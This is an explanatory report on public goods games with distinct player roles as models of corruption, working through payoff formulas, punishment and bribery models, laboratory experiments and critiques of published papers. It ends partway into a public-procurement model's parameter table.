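# Public goods games with distinct player roles as models of corruption and other collective misconduct

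## What a public goods game is and how misconduct enters it

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to pay into a shared pool. The pool grows by a fixed factor, and everyone then takes an equal share, including those who paid nothing. Economists run the game in laboratories with real money, and theorists study it on paper and in simulations. It is a simple model of taxes, orderly queues, strikes and other cases in which people gain together from something that each would rather leave to the others.

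In the plain game, all players have the same choices. Corruption seldom works this way, because a bribe needs someone to pay it and someone with a power worth paying for. Researchers who model corruption therefore give players different roles, each with its own choices and payoffs, such as citizen and judge, contractor and official, or player and umpire. Often one role can punish the others. Researchers call the player in that role a leader, a judge or an umpire, depending on the study; this report uses "enforcer" for all of them. All of these models build on the plain game, and several disputes about corruption depend on features already present in it.

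### The linear game

Suppose that each of $n$ players starts with $y$ points and that player $i$ pays $g_i$ of them into the pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor $r$, the multiplier, and divides the result equally. Player $i$ ends the round with

$$\pi_i = y - g_i + \frac{r}{n}\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n).$$

The fraction $r/n$ is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each player gets back from one point in the pool. The game is linear because the hundredth point in the pool returns as much as the first.

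Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used groups of four, 20 points each and an MPCR of 0.4, which means a multiplier of 1.6. A point that a player keeps is worth 1 to that player and nothing to anyone else. A point in the pool brings 0.4 to its giver and 0.4 to each of the other three, 1.6 in all. If players either keep everything or pay in everything, one player's earnings look like this:

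| Others who pay in 20 | Earnings from keeping 20 | Earnings from paying in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | 44 | 32 |

Paying in costs a player 12 points in every row of the table. A player's *best reply* is the choice that earns that player the most given what the others do. Here it is always to keep the money, so keeping it is a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is the best reply whatever the others do. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per player, in which everyone is playing a best reply, so nobody gains by changing alone. This game has a single equilibrium, in which nobody pays in and everyone ends with 20 points. If all four had paid in, each would have ended with 32. Taking a share of the pool without paying in is called *free riding*.

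The dilemma exists only when the multiplier is between 1 and $n$. Below 1, contributing reduces the group's total money. Above $n$, the MPCR exceeds 1 and each player profits from contributing. Some theorists remove the upper limit: Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, divide each contribution among the other players only, so players get nothing back from their own contributions and are tempted to free ride however large the multiplier is. The two versions have similar names, but the same multiplier means something different in each.

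Players start by contributing more than the equilibrium predicts and then drift towards it, at least under the rules of Fehr and Gächter's sessions with students. Players whose groups changed every round contributed 3.7 of their 20 points on average, and by the tenth round 75 per cent of them contributed nothing. Players who stayed in one group averaged 7.5 points, and 53 per cent contributed nothing at the end. Contributions can be far higher under other rules. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game at once, among them group size (2 to 20), the MPCR (0.06 to 0.7) and whether players could chat. Without punishment, their participants contributed 73 per cent of what they had. A model in which everybody free rides by default therefore rests on assumptions about the setting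 as well as about human nature.

### Punishment, and who pays for it

Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to the round, in which players saw what each member had contributed and could spend points to punish one another. Each unit of punishment took away a tenth of the target's earnings from that round. One unit cost 1 point, two cost 2, three cost 4, and ten cost 30. A player who cares only about money never punishes in a one-off encounter, because it costs points and brings nothing back. The other players can foresee this, so the threat of punishment is not credible and zero contribution is still the equilibrium.

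The students behaved quite differently. In the changing groups, contributions averaged 11.5 points with punishment available and 3.7 without it. In the fixed groups, they averaged 17.0 with punishment and 7.5 without. When punishment was available, 82.5 per cent of the fixed-group players contributed all 20 points in the last round. Players directed the punishment at low contributors. A fixed-group player who contributed at least 14 points less than the others' average received 6.8 units of punishment on average, enough to lose two thirds of the round's earnings.

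Punishing is itself a public good, and contributors do better by leaving it to others, which is called the second-order free-rider problem. In the bottom row of the table, one free rider has 44 points and three contributors have 24 each. If each contributor buys two units of punishment, the free rider loses 60 per cent and ends on 17.6, less than the 32 that contributing would have earned, and each punisher is left with 22. If one of the three contributors doesn't punish, the free rider still drops to 26.4, which is also less than 32, but that contributor keeps 24 points while the two punishers have 22.

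In a model where better-earning strategies spread, the 2-point gap eventually lets free riders return. Ishikawa and Fontanari describe the sequence for a population in which anyone can meet anyone. Punishers drive out the free riders. Contributors who never punish then drive out the punishers, because they do not give up points to punish. Free riders then return, since nobody is left to punish them. Punishing the non-punishers does not close the gap, because once the free riders are gone, nobody can tell which contributors would have punished them. Punishers can win, however, if players meet only fixed neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) takes up the problem again, with a multiplier that changes with the mix of strategies in the population.

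Higher contributions are also a poor measure of whether punishment did any good, because both the punisher and the punished lose money. In an experiment by Alsobay and colleagues with 7,100 participants and 360 conditions, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributed and 1 that everybody contributed in full. In their follow-up games, where they ran each setting 8 to 12 times, the effect of punishment on efficiency ranged from a 44 per cent loss to a 29 per cent gain, and whether players could talk to each other was the best single predictor of which it would be. Anyone who models an anticorruption measure as a form of punishment needs to specify whether the model is about contributions or efficiency.

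The other answer to the second-order problem is to pay for punishment in advance. Under institutional punishment, also called pool punishment, players fund a police force or a sheriff before anyone has misbehaved. This costs money even when there are no offenders, and it has one large advantage: a person who has not paid for the sheriff is visible at once, offenders or no offenders, and the sheriff can fine that person as well. Ishikawa and Fontanari work out how big the fines must be. A population in which everyone pays both the contribution and the upkeep can hold out against newcomers if the fine for skipping the upkeep exceeds the upkeep, and the fine for skipping both exceeds the two together. With a contribution of 20 and an upkeep of 3 per head, that means fines above 3 and above 23. (In Fehr and Gächter's version of the game, where 8 of the 20 points come back to the giver, 15 would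 do for the second.)

However, a population of free riders is also stable, whatever the fines, because a lone citizen who pays for a sheriff gets no sheriff. The starting point decides which of the two stable outcomes a population reaches, a property called bistability. This makes a sheriff easier to keep than to establish, which helps to reconcile two findings. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, found that most subjects chose the paid third party over punishing others themselves, provided it also punished those who did not fund it. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, report that such institutions rarely emerge in models with very large populations. Much of the work since has been on funding. Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016), in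 *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, let followers decide whether to finance a punishing leader. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, tested whether a system does better when it punishes people who do not fund it before those who do not contribute to the public good.

All of this assumes that the sheriff does the job. Lee, Iwasa and colleagues (2019) drop that assumption in *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption*, which uses a two-player version of the game. Each player can confer a benefit of 1 on the other at a cost of 0.5, and each pays an umpire a fee of 0.2. An honest umpire fines a cheat 2, so against a cooperative partner cheating earns −1.2 and cooperating earns 0.3. A corrupt umpire takes a bribe of 0.2 instead of imposing the fine, which raises the payoff from cheating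 a cooperative partner to 0.6. Cheating is then the dominant strategy again, and both players end up with −0.4, compared with 0 if there were no umpire. With a corrupt umpire, cheating is dominant whenever the bribe is smaller than the cost of cooperating, and a self-interested umpire has an incentive to keep the bribe below that level.

### Two readings of misconduct

Where exactly is the corruption in such a game? Modellers have given two answers, and they are easy to run together.

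On one reading, misconduct is free riding. The tax evader, the official who pockets part of the road budget and the contractor who waters the concrete all take from a pool that a large group has filled, and the payoff table above describes them well enough. A modeller who adopts this reading has to say what the pool is, and the literature is surprisingly vague about that. Marquette and Peiffer (2018), in *Grappling with the "real politics" of systemic corruption*, write that, as far as they know, nobody has established which collective good corruption is supposed to reduce. They suggest two candidates, good government in the abstract and the state's ability to deliver services. The two would need different multipliers and quite possibly different groups.

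On the other reading, misconduct is cooperation, only with the wrong people. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, calls corruption "competing scales of cooperation". A leader who gives a daughter a government contract is cooperating with family, a manager who hires a friend is cooperating with friends, and a bribe is a cooperative act between two people. Each undermines cooperation at the level of the state. Kinship and the returning of favours hold the small circle together, and nothing so dependable holds a nation of strangers together, which is why he regards corruption as easier to explain than its absence. (He and his colleagues also built a laboratory game on the idea, in which players could bribe the punishing leader.)

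A small extension of the four-player game makes this precise. Suppose that two of the four open a side pool with a multiplier of 1.3, which only those two share. One point is then worth the following:

| Where the point goes | To its owner | To the pair | To all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Side pool of two | 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Main pool of four | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

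A different choice scores highest in each column. A selfish player keeps the point, a loyal partner puts it in the side pool, and a good citizen puts it in the main pool. The partner makes a real sacrifice of 0.35 per point, though it is smaller than the citizen's 0.6. The side pool becomes corrupt when the money or power in it belonged to all four players, which the payoffs alone don't show. Like any other pool, it is open to free riding, because one of the pair can take the partner's favour and return nothing.

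The two readings lead to opposite expectations about group size, although both assume that small groups cooperate more easily than large ones. If misconduct is free riding, a larger group should have more of it, because each point contributed returns less to its giver when the multiplier is fixed, and because everyone in a large group waits for someone else to do the punishing. If misconduct is instead cooperation inside a ring, the same difficulties should make a larger ring less able to sustain it. Fifty clerks will find it harder than five to share out bribes and keep quiet, since any one of them can talk or keep more than the agreed share. A claim that larger groups are less corrupt therefore needs to specify whether the group is the public or the ring. In a real case the two may well grow together, and then neither reading alone can predict whether misconduct will rise or fall.

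### Collective action or principal and agent

Political scientists have argued over a related question, mostly without using games. The older view treats corruption as a principal-agent problem, in which an agent, such as a customs officer, is supposed to act for a principal, such as a minister, but has interests of their own. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Three Reasons Anticorruption Academics Fail* (2021) explains that this is hard to fix because the principal may be unable to see what the agent does, and may also know less than the agent about what ought to be done. Corruption usually involves two such relationships, as Marquette and Peiffer set out, with officials answering to a political leader and the leader answering to the public. The remedies that follow from this view are less discretion, closer monitoring and stiffer penalties.

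Persson, Rothstein and Teorell (2013), in *Why Anticorruption Reform Fails*, argued that this view is wrong about thoroughly corrupt countries. From interviews in Kenya and Uganda, they concluded that the remedies depend on a principal who wants to apply them, and that where corruption is general there may be no such person. They say such countries have a collective action problem. People take part in corruption because they expect nearly everyone else to, and a person who refuses loses by it and changes little. The poor record of anticorruption programmes gives the argument some support. Marquette and Peiffer cite a review of the evidence that found clear support for only one kind of reform, better management of public money. But a remedy can fail for lack of political backing even when the diagnosis is right, so the record alone is not enough to choose between the two views.

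Marquette and Peiffer reply that the critics misrepresent principal-agent theory. The theory assumes that principals have interests, not that they are principled, so it covers a minister with no stake in honest customs. They add that both theories describe the same calculation, in which a person weighs the gain from a corrupt act against the chance of being held to account, and that better monitoring lowers the temptation under either theory. The Global Anticorruption Blog post goes further and argues that it is a mistake to treat the theories as rivals. If the leaders are thieves, then the citizens are principals with a bad agent, which is the same problem one level up.

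Rothstein (2018), in *Fighting Systemic Corruption*, restated the case for collective action. Persson, Rothstein and Teorell (2019), in *Getting the basic nature of systemic corruption right*, replied to Marquette and Peiffer that tools from principal-agent theory will not solve the collective action problem and that elites are the last people who will carry out reform. They also objected to the suggestion that corruption persists because it solves problems for people, such as getting access to a clinic or protection in a violent town. They wrote that corruption may do this for individuals in the short term and still be a problem for society as a whole. Both claims are consistent with the side-pool table, because a point in the side pool is worth more to the pair than a point in the main pool but less to the group of four.

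Marquette and Peiffer make the stronger case on whether corruption can be both kinds of problem, but their critics are right that honesty becomes more worthwhile as others become honest. The plain linear public goods game cannot represent this, because contributing leaves a player 12 points worse off whether nobody else contributes or everybody does. A modeller who wants corruption to reinforce itself has to add something that makes a player's best reply depend on what others do, such as a sheriff who exists only if enough people fund one. Even if corruption does reinforce itself, it does not follow that only sudden, sweeping reform can work, as some reformers infer. *Corruption as a Self-Reinforcing Trap* (Stephenson, 2020) shows that a self-reinforcing process may equally strengthen the case for sustained, gradual reform.

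A game with separate roles can include both problems. In the one devised by Lee and colleagues, the two players face a collective action problem with each other. They also face a principal-agent problem with the umpire, because they pay for honest enforcement but must spend more to find out whether they are getting it.

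## Choosing the player roles and what each may do

Each role has its own set of choices. In a bribery experiment, for example, a judge can accept money and impose fines, while a citizen can do neither. Players who differ only in wealth, pay or the size of their contributions still have the same role. Both kinds of difference make the basic public goods game asymmetric, but only a difference in roles gives a player a decision that others can pay to influence.

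### Unequal players and different roles

Flores, Vainstein and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, studied inequality within one role. They placed players on a square grid and had each contributor give 0.5, 1 or 2 units. A player who copied a neighbour's strategy also copied the size of their contribution. When all contributors gave the same amount, the multiplier they needed to survive was about 4.3 for 0.5 units, 4.58 for 1 unit and 4.8 for 2 units. In a mixed population, large contributors survived at multipliers slightly below what they needed without other contributors, but only beside small contributors, whose numbers they reduced. When there were no free riders, the smallest contributors behaved like free riders towards the rest.

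A model of this kind can represent rich and poor taxpayers and show whether inequality itself raises or lowers contributions, but it cannot represent bribery. One test of whether two players differ in role or are only unequal is whether one could become the other by copying its choices. A small contributor on the grid can become a large one this way, but a citizen cannot become a judge.

Giving players different labels but the same choices is halfway to giving them distinct roles. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides a population into two subsets, and contributors in each pay to fine free riders in the other subset only. The paper uses leaders and followers as one example, but leaders in the model have the same choices as followers, and nobody offers a bribe. The model fits two bodies that watch each other, such as rival parties, better than a hierarchy.

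Full contribution is stable in this model only if the expected fines are large enough to deter members of both subsets from defecting. Let subset A make up a share $a$ of the population, and let a contributor in A impose a fine $\gamma_A$ and one in B a fine $\gamma_B$. When everyone else contributes, a member of B who stops contributing loses $(n-1)\,a\,\gamma_A$ on average, and a member of A who stops loses $(n-1)(1-a)\,\gamma_B$. Both losses must exceed $1 - r/n$, the net cost of contributing one unit. With groups of five, fines of 0.4 and 40 per cent of the population in A, the losses are 0.64 for B and 0.96 for A. The net cost must therefore be below 0.64, which requires a multiplier $r$ above 1.8.

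Feng and colleagues conclude that symmetrical punishment sustains cooperation and that unfair punishment inevitably destroys it, but their own condition supports a narrower claim. In the simulations behind this conclusion, the multiplier was 3 and they lowered B's fine from 0.4 to as little as 0.2, after which both subsets ended up free riding. At 0.2, the condition requires a multiplier of only 2.6, so full contribution was still stable. Contribution collapsed because the population started with too few contributors to reach that state. Halving one fine also weakens punishment as a whole, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unfairness. Equal fines are also unbalanced when the subsets differ in size, because the threat to each subset depends on the other's fine multiplied by the other's share of the population.

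Models of corruption need real differences in what players may do. The main designs differ in who holds the power and who pays for its use:

| Design | Choices of the powerful player | Who pays whom | What counts as misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer drawn from the group | Punish, take bribes or do nothing | Members pay whichever member holds office | Free riding; taking bribes |
| Separate population of enforcers | Fine offenders or take their bribes | Citizens pay officials | Evasion; taking bribes |
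| Enforcers who also contribute | Contribute, fund enforcement, and fine or take bribes | Free riders pay some of the contributors | Free riding; taking bribes |
| Manager of the pool | Pass the pool on or keep part of it | Everyone pays the manager, without agreeing to | Theft from the pool |
| Two-party deal with passive victims | Accept or refuse an offer | A citizen pays an official, and bystanders lose | The deal itself |

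### An enforcer drawn from the group

In Liu and Chen's model (*Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors*, 2022), everyone pays a tax and decides whether to contribute, and then one randomly chosen member of the group becomes the leader. The leader may spend the taxes on punishment, accept bribes or do nothing. The leader is chosen again in every game, so the same person sometimes pays bribes and sometimes receives them, and no separate class lives off corruption.

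Suppose that free riders offer a bribe $h$ with probability $q_D$, contributors offer it with probability $q_C$, and the leader accepts with probability $s$. Working through Liu and Chen's payoffs, bribery adds

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,s\,h\,(q_D-q_C)$$

to a contributor's advantage over a free rider. With five players, a bribe of 1, $s = 0.6$, $q_D = 0.8$ and $q_C = 0.3$, this comes to 0.24, which lowers the multiplier that contributors need by 1.2. Bribery helps cooperation in this case. If contributors are the keener bribers, with $q_C = 0.6$ and $q_D = 0.5$, the required multiplier rises by 0.24.

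Liu and Chen report that corruption reduces cooperation when contributors are more inclined to bribe than free riders are. This is because a bribe never reduces the payer's expected fine in their model, so it is only an added cost, which falls more heavily on whichever type bribes more often. Each type's probability of offering a bribe is fixed, so players cannot learn that bribing gains them nothing. A modeller who wants bribes to protect free riders needs payoffs in which a bribe lowers the expected fine.

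In laboratory versions, the enforcer is usually chosen once and the roles then stay fixed. *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis, 2026) describes a game with three citizens and a judge, based on a design from Buffat and Senn's *Corruption, norm enforcement and cooperation*. Each citizen can put up to 20 points into a pool, which is multiplied by 1.6. The judge contributes nothing but takes a quarter of the pool. Each citizen can then offer the judge up to 5 more points. The judge sees every contribution and offer, accepts or rejects each offer, and has 15 deduction points to distribute. Each deduction point used takes 1 point from the judge and 3 from the target.

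A share of the pool gives even a selfish judge some reason to punish free riders, provided that punishment makes them contribute later. Without the share, that reason disappears. If all three citizens contribute everything, the share is worth 24 points, while their bribes can total at most 15. One citizen who switches from contributing nothing to contributing everything brings the judge 8 points, more than the 5 that citizen could offer as a bribe. Buffat and Senn nevertheless found that cooperation was 30 per cent lower when citizens could bribe the punisher.

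The design also has to specify whom the enforcer may punish. Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023), in *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law*, varied this experimentally, protecting high contributors from the official's punishment in some sessions and not in others. A modeller can easily make this choice without meaning to. In nearly all of Liu and Chen's numerical examples, a punishing leader spends 60 per cent of the taxes on fining contributors, which describes a predatory state rather than a weak one.

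### A separate population of enforcers

*Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) places citizens on one grid and officials on another of the same size. Each official supervises one citizen and that citizen's four neighbours. Citizens pay their taxes or evade them, and officials are fair or corrupt. Citizens copy only citizens and officials copy only officials, which fits the fact that people do not usually become tax inspectors because they noticed that inspectors earn more. The number of officials therefore never changes, so the model can show what makes officials honest but not whether a society will have officials at all.

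Taxpayers put 1 unit into the pool. Under a fair official, an evader pays a fine $\alpha$, and under a corrupt one a bribe of $\alpha\beta$, where $\beta$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Every official receives a fee $m$ for each taxpayer in the group. A corrupt official also receives $\beta$ from each evader and bears a cost $\gamma$ for keeping the bribes hidden. Among five people of whom $k$ evade, officials earn

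$$\text{fair: } m(5-k), \qquad \text{corrupt: } m(5-k)+\beta k-\gamma.$$

At $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, one evader is enough to make corruption profitable.

In the simulations, raising the fine from 1.1 to 1.6 lowered the multiplier at which taxpayers first appeared from about 2.37 to 1.75. Both very small and very large bribes favored honesty. With a fine of 1.2, honesty took over both grids when $\beta$ was below 0.06, needed the highest multiplier when $\beta$ was about 0.45, and prevailed again above 0.75, even at low multipliers. Very small bribes do not cover an official's cost of hiding them, and very large ones deter evasion much as a fine would. At a multiplier of 2, an evader saves 0.6 per group, so evading under a corrupt official stops paying once $1.2\beta$ exceeds 0.6, or $\beta$ exceeds 0.5.

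Li and colleagues recommend better pay for officials, because taxpayers appeared at a multiplier of 2.18 when the officials' fee, $m$, was 0.2, but only at 2.3 when it was 0.05. This conclusion depends on details of the payoffs. Fair and corrupt officials in the same group receive the same $m$, so it does not affect the difference between their payoffs. It favours honesty only because fair officials tend to have more taxpayers around them. The fee is therefore closer to a commission on compliance than to a salary, and a flat salary would not have the same effect. The fee also costs citizens nothing, since it is not deducted from the pool.

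The other detail is that the evader pays $\alpha\beta$ but the official receives only $\beta$, so a higher fine makes bribes more expensive for evaders without making them more tempting to officials. If the official received the full payment, raising the fine from 1.1 to 1.6 would increase what the official receives per evader from 0.33 to 0.48. Higher fines would then deter evaders but make corruption more tempting to officials, and the simulations cannot show which effect would be larger.

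### Enforcers who are also contributors

*Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2019) puts everyone in a single large population, where each player is a contributor, a free rider or an enforcer. Enforcers contribute to the public good, as contributors do, and also pay an upkeep $G$ for the right to punish. Enforcement is a strategy that brings a role with it. Anyone can become an enforcer by copying one, so players take up or leave the role depending on its payoff.

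Corruption is a matter of chance on both sides. A free rider offers a bribe with probability $q$ and an enforcer is willing to take it with probability $p$, so a bribe changes hands with probability $pq$. If it does, the free rider loses $h$ and the enforcer gains $b$. Otherwise the free rider pays a fine $B$, which is at least as large as $h$. Set the contribution at 1, and let $n_C$, $n_D$ and $n_P$ be the numbers of contributors, free riders and enforcers among a player's $n-1$ partners. The payoffs are then

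$$\pi_C=\frac{r}{n}(n_C+n_P+1)-1,$$

$$\pi_D=\frac{r}{n}(n_C+n_P)-n_P L, \qquad L=(1-pq)B+pqh,$$

$$\pi_P=\frac{r}{n}(n_C+n_P+1)-1-G+n_D T, \qquad T=pqb.$$

A free rider expects to lose $L$ to each enforcer, and an enforcer expects to collect $T$ from each free rider. A replicator equation describes how strategies that earn more than the average become more common.

An enforcer's payoff differs from a plain contributor's only by $-G + n_D T$, so bribes are the only income that pays for policing in this model. If nobody ever takes a bribe, $T$ is zero and enforcers always earn $G$ less than contributors. They die out, and free riders take over.

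All three types earn the same when free riders make up a share $G/[(n-1)T]$ of the population and enforcers a share $(1-r/n)/[(n-1)L]$, provided that the two shares add up to less than 1. Enforcers' bribes then cover their upkeep, and free riders' expected losses cancel what they save by free riding. This mix is stable if $T$ is larger than $L$ and unstable if $T$ is smaller. If the two are equal, the population circles around the mix forever.

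Liu and colleagues worked through five cases, all with groups of five, a multiplier of 3, and an upkeep and a fine of 0.5 each:

| Bribe paid, $h$ | Bribe received, $b$ | $pq$ | $L$ | $T$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.64 | Stable mix: 24.9% contributors, 19.5% free riders, 55.6% enforcers |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 82% enforcers, 18% free riders, no plain contributors |
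| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Regular cycles |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.32 | Growing cycles, with nearly everyone of one type at a time |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Free riders take over |

In these cycles, free riding spreads when most players contribute. Some players then become enforcers to collect bribes from the free riders. Once enforcers are common, too few free riders remain for bribes to cover the cost of enforcing, so players stop enforcing and only contribute.

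The paper presents it as unexpected that corruption can stabilise cooperation, but the two stable mixes in the table need enforcers to receive eight times what free riders pay. Any stable mix needs $b$ to be larger than $h$, because $L$ is never smaller than $pqh$ and $T$ could not otherwise exceed $L$. That might fit a favour that takes little from the giver, such as a job for an official's nephew, but it does not fit cash. If the enforcer receives exactly what the free rider pays, no fixed mix is stable, and the population either cycles or ends with free riders alone. In a population of ordinary size, growing cycles would sooner or later wipe out one of the types, unless random exploration brought it back.

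The first two rows also show why contributions are a poor measure of honesty. Enforcers contribute to the pool too, so 80 per cent of players contribute in the first row and 82 per cent in the second, even though every encounter between a free rider and an enforcer in the second row ends in a bribe.

*Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2013) uses a similar design but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its enforcers fund an authority that also fines people who do not fund it, and without corruption the enforcers take over the population. The paper then adds "corruptors", who pay the authority a fee to escape punishment. Under strong central punishment, only 49 per cent of the population contributed in the long run, and 19 per cent were corruptors. Under weak central punishment, 93 per cent were contributors who punished free riders themselves.

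Whether bribery helps or harms enforcement thus depends largely on whether enforcers have another means of support. They have none in the model of Liu and colleagues, so bribes can only help, whereas the institution in the model of Abdallah and colleagues already works and bribes can only damage it.

The permitted strategies matter just as much. Abdallah and colleagues' warning about strong central punishment held when players had to choose between funding the authority and punishing free riders in person, because the authority fined those who only punished in person. When players could do both, 96 per cent did so under strong central punishment, and cooperation stayed high.

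### A manager who can take from the pool

Embezzlement can be modeled without a briber, using a manager who holds the pool and can pay out all of it or keep a share $s$. The contributors have no say in this choice. The leader in Liu and Chen's model is similar but spends the taxes on punishment and cannot keep them. Laboratory games with a rent-taking administrator are a closer match.

A modeller has to decide whether the manager takes points before or after the pool is multiplied. In the four-player game with 20 points each and a multiplier of 1.6, full contribution grows the pool from 80 to 128 points, and each player gets 32 if the manager takes nothing. A manager who takes a quarter of the 128 gets 32 points and leaves the players with 24 each. A manager who takes a quarter of the original 80 gets only 20 points, and the remaining 60 grow to 96, which again leaves the players with 24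 each. The players cannot tell the difference, but the total is 12 points lower in the second case because the stolen points were never multiplied. Early theft therefore destroys wealth instead of only moving it, as when a contractor's cement is sold off before the bridge is built.

In both cases the MPCR falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Once the manager takes more than 37.5 per cent, the players would be better off with no pool. Selfish players would not react to any of this, because they contribute nothing even with an honest manager. Theft can therefore reduce contributions in the model only if players have some reason to contribute when the manager is honest.

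### Two parties and passive victims

*Framing effects on bribery behaviour* (Gaggero, Appleton and Song, 2018) uses a game for 15 players: five citizens, five officials and five other members of society. Each citizen meets one official, once and anonymously, and may offer a bribe of 1 to 20 units for a service worth 20. The official accepts or refuses. Citizens and officials start with 35 units each. Making an offer costs the citizen 5 and accepting one costs the official 5, which stands for the risk of getting caught. The other members of society start with 25 each, make no decisions and lose 4 each for every successful bribe.

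| | No offer | Offer refused | Bribe $b$ accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | 35 | 30 | $50-b$ |
| Official | 35 | 35 | $30+b$ |
| Each member of society | no loss | no loss | loses 4 |

Any bribe from 6 to 14 leaves both parties better off. Together they gain 10 units, and the five bystanders lose 20 in total. If all five pairs make a deal, each bystander ends with 5 units instead of 25.

Gaggero and colleagues ran 54 sessions with students in China and Uganda, some using the words "citizen", "official" and "bribe" and others using "player A", "player B" and "offer". In China, an average of about 4.6 of the five possible bribes went through under either wording. In Uganda, the average was 4.46 with the neutral wording and 3.42 with the corruption wording. Among the Ugandan students, the corruption wording raised the share of citizens who offered nothing from 11 to 31 per cent, and the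 share of officials who would accept nothing from 5 to 20 per cent. The payoffs were the same under both wordings, so a model that defines roles only by choices and payoffs would predict no difference.

Deals of this kind can also take place within a public goods game, as in *Controlling systemic corruption through group size and salary dispersion of public servants* (2023), which models public procurement with contractors and officials as the two types of player.

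### Questions to ask of a design

The 15-player game has no shared pool. Nobody contributes, and there is no multiplier or marginal per capita return (MPCR), so findings about how these affect cooperation do not carry over to it. Group size also means something different. Adding a sixth pair would raise a bystander's greatest possible loss from 20 to 24 units but would not change the incentives of the first five pairs. A modeller who overlooked this might mistake the extra harm in a larger group for evidence that larger groups are more corrupt.

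Who bears the loss matters just as much. Citizens and officials in the 15-player game lose nothing when other pairs make deals, so they have no common interest in stopping corruption. If the same loss of 20 units fell equally on all 15 players, a pair would still gain 7.3 units from its own deal, but if all five pairs made deals, each pair would end up 3.3 units worse off than if every pair were honest. The game would then be a collective action problem, even though the bribe, the service and the total harm are unchanged. *A corruption dilemma*, by Ahloy, Gilland and Hamman, tests a game of this second type, in which an accepted bribe may impose costs on the briber as well as on other participants. A modeller who assigns the loss to the wrong players may recommend appealing to a common interest that the players do not have.

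A cash bribe should leave the sum of all payoffs unchanged unless the model gives a reason for the change, so it is useful to compare the sum before and after a single bribe. In Liu and colleagues' stable mixes, each bribe creates 0.7 units from nothing. In Li and colleagues' model, with a fine of 1.2 and a $\beta$ of 0.3, the evader pays 0.36 and the official receives 0.30.

Models often give players no way to leave the game. In the umpire game of Lee and colleagues, both players get −0.4 under corruption, although they would get 0 without an umpire. Real people in that position would try to trade elsewhere or do without, so a model that doesn't let them leave will overstate how much a corrupt enforcer can extract. Abdallah and colleagues include "loners", who take a small fixed payoff instead of playing. Under strong central punishment, loners made up 20 per cent of the population. Without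 that option, they would have had to be either contributors or offenders in the model.

The terms of exit need the same care. In one version of the game that Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis describe, a citizen can sit out a round and keep all 25 points. A citizen who stays, contributes nothing and offers no bribe also has at least 25 points before the judge's deductions. A purely selfish citizen would therefore leave only out of fear of punishment, so an exit is not necessarily a protest against bribery. An exit also changes the game for those who remain. When one citizen leaves, three people share the pool instead of four, so the MPCR rises from 0.4 to 0.53 if the multiplier stays the same. When two leave, there is no pool and no bribery.

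Finally, the model must specify whether an official who accepts a bribe can still punish the briber. In the models of Li and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, the official cannot, so the bribe is an enforceable contract and a rational offender will pay anything up to the fine. In the game with three citizens and a judge, the two decisions are separate, and the judge may keep the bribe and still punish the briber. A citizen who keeps 20 points instead of contributing them gains 12, and a bribe of 5 reduces the gain to 7. Three deduction points would turn it into a loss of 2. Whether bribery is profitable therefore depends on trust, which repeated play can build. Buffat and Senn found that the punisher tends to reciprocate bribes. A model that treats the bribe as a guarantee will overstate how well bribery works between strangers, and it will leave out measures that work by making bribers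 and officials distrust each other.

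## Writing the payoffs and rules: officials and contractors in public procurement

When a government buys roads, software or school meals from private firms, the contractor can charge too much, and the official can demand money before approving a fair contract or take a cut of an inflated one. *Controlling systemic corruption through group size and salary dispersion of public servants*, by Valverde, Fernández and colleagues, simulates 500 contractors and 500 officials who learn by copying peers who earn more. Its main conclusion is that corruption falls when groups are large and officials' salaries are fairly equal. A reader can work out by hand what each player gains in the model, and some of the results do not fit the paper's conclusions.

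### The payoffs

Each official deals with one contractor at a time, and each is either honest or corrupt. A corrupt contractor adds a surcharge to the price. A corrupt official takes a bribe from an honest contractor or a share of the surcharge from a corrupt one. An honest official fines a corrupt contractor and keeps a small part of the fine as a reward. An outside body, such as an audit office, may also detect the corruption.

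| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Real value of the contract | 1 |
| $\omega$ | Official's salary | 0.5 on average |
| $\gamma$ | Surcharge, as a fraction of the contract | 0.1 |
| $b$ | Bribe from an honest contractor, as a fraction of the contract | 0.1 |
| $\delta$ | Corrupt official's share of the surcharge | 0.1 |
| $f$ | Fine, as a fraction of the contract | 0.1 |
| $\theta$ | Honest official's share of the fine | 0.01 |
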